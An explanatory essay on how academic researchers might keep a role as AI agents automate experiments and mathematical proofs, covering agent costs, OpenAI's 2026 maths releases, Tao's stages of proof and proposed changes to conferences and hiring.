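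Similar models tend to miss the same errors, which limits how much of the checking agents can do themselves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an experiment in which nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. Under the usual formula, k judges whose errors have a correlation ρ are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ρ must have been about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent ones. A person who makes different mistakes from the models therefore adds something that more AI judges cannot.

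### Work with a small budget, or where companies will not

Togelius and Yannakakis suggested several ways to use less computing power, such as testing an idea on a toy problem or building the smallest model that does a job, like one that runs on a device in a car. In a recent example of this kind of work, Patel and Han trained small language models and found that better data has saved more computing power than better methods.

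A small budget was an advantage when academics competed with companies that ran expensive projects, but it doesn't help against agents, which do best when each experiment is quick and needs little compute, as in Scientist World. If a problem is small enough for a student to study on one graphics card, an agent can try hundreds of ideas on it. The agent is less likely to overtake the student if the project also requires deciding what to measure.

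Academic researchers could also work on neglected questions. Togelius and Yannakakis helped build a research community around software that creates game levels automatically. The subject was obscure when they started, and researchers later used it to help reinforcement-learning agents cope with unfamiliar situations. Few people can now count on having that much time to develop an obscure subject. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect that, before each new model, a developer could run agents over a hundred whole fields and publish the output as an advertisement.

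The advice to do work that would embarrass a company has held up better, because it depends on what companies want rather than on what their models can do. To question the "neutral English" of other writing assistants, one of the two professors helped build one that assumes its user writes like Chuck Tingle, an author of absurd erotica. The professors doubted that Amazon or Google would have cleared it for publication. Audits of companies' claims are a more conventional example. Outsiders documented the 27 private model versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, which Meta had little reason to publicise.

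### Take methods into another field

Many organisations have data that no public benchmark contains. Researchers can work with them, or with other university departments, to apply machine learning to those data. Either Yannakakis or Togelius, for instance, worked with urban designers on plans to make parts of Boston more comfortable. The two warned that large AI conferences may reject such papers as outside their interests, so the work is more likely to produce new knowledge in the other field than a credential in machine learning.

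The telephone-network project at Nokia Bell Labs shows that human expertise can still improve on what AI agents design. Min and colleagues worked with 250,000 reports of network faults and tested each system on 7,600 queries. The system designed by people ranked a correct document first more often than the agents' best system, by 3.7 percentage points. With that many queries, each score has a standard error of only about half a point, so chance cannot explain the lead. The human-designed system also found a correct document in the first ten results for 78% of queries, compared with 63% for the agents.

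But the owner of the data may not need an academic. GPT-OSS, a free model, ran on local machines with no information about the human design and did better than a team of commercial agents that had that information. An organisation could therefore run agents on confidential data without sending the data anywhere. However, Min and colleagues found that somebody had to look after the agents, because they stalled, repeated experiments and left graphics processors idle. Eventually, a simple script restarted the agent each time it stopped.

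Work that requires a laboratory or patients is better protected. When Gusev and Bernal Neira asked their agents about catalysis, the use of materials to speed up chemical reactions, the agents proposed experiments that nobody has run, and people are still needed to run them. But the agents did the reading and planning, so a researcher whose contribution is the analysis is in much the same position as a theorist.

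### Direct agents oneself

An academic can also use agents to do the research. The cost is now within reach of many research groups:

| Project | What the agents produced | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, one run with Cursor's agent | 10 to 20 experiments | $150–200 |
| FARS | One paper, usually below conference standard | $1,120 |
| ScientistTwo | One paper that beats a published method | $3,765 |
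| Gusev and Bernal Neira, first four weeks | 45 potential papers, 22 of them drafted | Over $15,000 at metered prices |

Gusev and Bernal Neira paid $800 a month for four subscriptions. They mainly told the agents to keep making progress and to have a fresh agent review every result. The same kind of prompt produced something in all four of the areas outside their own research.

In *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) describe a system that uses 23 specialised agents to turn a researcher's hypothesis in machine-learning theory into a draft paper. They say this often takes around a thousand prompts with ordinary tools, and they aim for at most ten. Agents planned better when they argued with one another from different goals, such as practical use and mathematical rigour. The system can check that a draft is complete and consistent, but a person still has to judge whether it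 is correct and new.

Gusev and Bernal Neira raise an objection to their own work: if the human contribution is a short prompt, it is hard to justify paying a researcher to write it, because anyone who cares about the problem could pay the model's developer directly. They had spent months building tools to guide agents step by step, and never got far enough to judge the results. When they stopped guiding the agents, the agents produced results in a day. Engineers at Meta did improve their agents' work by stepping in, so the value of a researcher's guidance probably depends on how often the agents get stuck and whether the researcher knows why.

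A developer can also outspend anyone else who directs agents. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked with commercial agents for about a year on whether equations of fluid flow can break down, and posted proofs for two systems of equations in September 2026. The next day OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations, the most famous equations of fluid flow, can break down when an outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid several million dollars for such a run. Buckmaster says OpenAI started after hearing of the pair's progress, while OpenAI says it found no influence from Buckmaster's prompts.

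### Theory as a refuge

The results of the autumn of 2026 suggest that theory is not safe from AI. It might seem safer than experiments because a proof needs few graphics processors, and because Lu and colleagues excluded theorem papers from their contests between agents and published methods.

Most of Gusev and Bernal Neira's output was theoretical. The largest part concerned optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers and some relationships are nonlinear. Most drafts made incremental advances, such as replacing a general bound with an exact constant for particular cases. A few were more ambitious, including one that disproves a published conjecture and another that resolves three, with Lean proofs for several of the claims. Gusev and Bernal Neira have not finished checking that the Lean statements match the drafts.

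On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company said it had given its model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so the model made reportable progress on about one in eleven. That rate would be low for a person who spends years on each problem, but it is very good for a machine that can attempt thousands.

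OpenAI released solutions to major problems in optimisation on November 24. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, discusses three of them: a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, and a fast way to find the best strategy in a certain class of two-player games. The number of arithmetic steps in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends on the size of the problem and not on how many digits its numbers have. Kalai had organised online collaborations on the Hirsch problem in 2010 and on a question about families of sets in 2015. OpenAI's model solved both problems.

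Theory is exposed to automation because, once somebody has stated a theorem precisely, an agent can use the proof checker Lean to test its attempted proofs, much as it can use a benchmark to test a method. Theory that leads to a precise statement is therefore closer to an incremental benchmark paper than to the open questions on which agents failed.

A theorem can still be a poor guide to practice, which matters especially in machine-learning theory. Huiberts considers the two optimisation problems the biggest in the field, but thinks the Hirsch result has limited practical relevance. According to an AI model that Huiberts consulted, the smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions. More importantly, real simplex software does not move exactly from corner to corner. Somebody has to notice when assumptions no longer resemble the system they were meant to describe,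 and find better ones.

### Choosing, explaining and absorbing

In his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described the stages a proof goes through, which *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) lists as generation, verification, exposition, digestion and canonicalisation. In exposition, someone writes the proof so that others can follow it. In digestion, a community learns to use it, and in canonicalisation it becomes part of what every student learns. AI is already good at generation and is getting better at verification, so Tao expects the bottleneck to move to the later stages. He thinks a major result may soon have a verified proof that nobody understands well enough to explain.

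*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) is a first-hand account of AI-guided proofs about Banach spaces, which are infinite-dimensional generalisations of ordinary space. Checking the proofs slowed the work more than generating them. Experts in linear programming exchanged emails about OpenAI's November results, and one of them, Jesus De Loera, is planning an online seminar to study the results. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), the mathematicians advising OpenAI called its October release "the beginning, not the completion".

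Academic researchers can still sort through the results AI produces. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which AI screened 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 possible solutions. Graders checked 200 of them and found 63 correct and 13 meaningful, and most of the 13 were rediscoveries. Newer models would do better, but someone would still have to decide which results matter.

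Researchers can also contribute at the start of the process, by choosing problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports Maryna Viazovska's view that the value of mathematics lies in posing meaningful questions and understanding the answers. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that Tao's stages begin too late to include this work. For example, Alan Turing noticed in 1936 that a clerk following a rulebook could be treated as a mathematical object. That idea came before any proof, and the theory of computation depends on it. Truyen Tran's *PhD Resources* advises students to learn skills that stay useful for a long time, such as invention, mathematics and the ability to choose deep questions early.

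This role may not last. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that it will, because human attention is limited and mathematicians therefore decide what becomes part of mathematics, however many proofs companies generate. That shows people will keep choosing what to read, but not that anyone will pay as many of them to do it. Agents may also improve at the later stages. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents chose their own problems within a topic, and Tao expects AI to write better explanations, though he warns that too much polish can make a proof easy to read but hard to learn from.

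Absorbing results takes time even when the tools are good. Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that experts have checked. After OpenAI's October release, enthusiasts proposed formalising all of mathematics as fast as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues like the aim but fear that a rushed effort would do lasting damage (*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026). A recent formal proof of the classification of a large family of algebraic objects depends on an AI-written library, in which about 5,600 lines of definitions affect what the theorem states. According to the Xena post, nobody was known to have carefully checked all of them.

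### What institutions could change

Most of these options serve science better than they serve a student who needs three conference papers. Reformers therefore want to change what conferences accept and what employers give credit for.

One proposal is to give refutations and replications their own tracks. Conferences have tried parts of this. An ICLR 2025 workshop accepted a negative result from Sakana AI's AI Scientist, and NeurIPS has a label for negative results. But agents now reproduce papers well, so a replication track, which needs little original work, could fill up with their output. The NeurIPS position-paper track had a similar problem in 2026, when it received many apparently AI-written submissions. A conference could instead have agents rerun the code behind every accepted paper. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 physics papers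 and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them.

CRA has been asking departments for years to judge candidates on a few good papers, without much success. Gusev and Bernal Neira want employers, funders and rankings to stop counting papers altogether, because a paper can now cost almost nothing to produce. Reading three papers from each of 200 applicants, at two hours a paper, would however take a committee 1,200 hours. Reading only a shortlist of 20 would take 120 hours, but the committee would still need a quick way to choose the 20, and the one it knows is counting papers.

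Publishing before review is already normal, and preprints have not replaced conferences. arXiv, however, has recently restricted review articles and position papers. OpenAI's October release was an unusually large test of publishing before review. Within a day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on its construction. Quick publication exposed the mistake early, but the episode also shows how an unchecked result can spread into later work.

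Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest publishing each claim with a record of whether it was checked by machine, by agents, by a sample audit or by a person. A general note that a paper "comes with Lean code" is not enough, because the code may leave out some of the theorems, as OpenAI's Lean files did. Theorists can increasingly supply such a record themselves. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow to verify a paper formally. Experimentalists have no equivalent, because rerunning the code does not show that a baseline was fair.

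The last proposal is for universities or governments to provide computing power as they provide libraries. Gusev and Bernal Neira pose this as an open question. They note that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen five- to tenfold a year, which helps poorer groups catch up with last year's models but not this year's. Access to computing credit already depends partly on goodwill. For example, Google DeepMind gave Abdelmoneum and colleagues credit to test early versions of their system.

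More computing power would also create more work to check. If a university moved the annual cost of ten doctoral students into shared computing credit, it could buy about 210 papers at ScientistTwo's average price. Spending three working days checking each paper would take about 630 days, or nearly three people working full time for a year. The university would have to find those people among researchers trained elsewhere.
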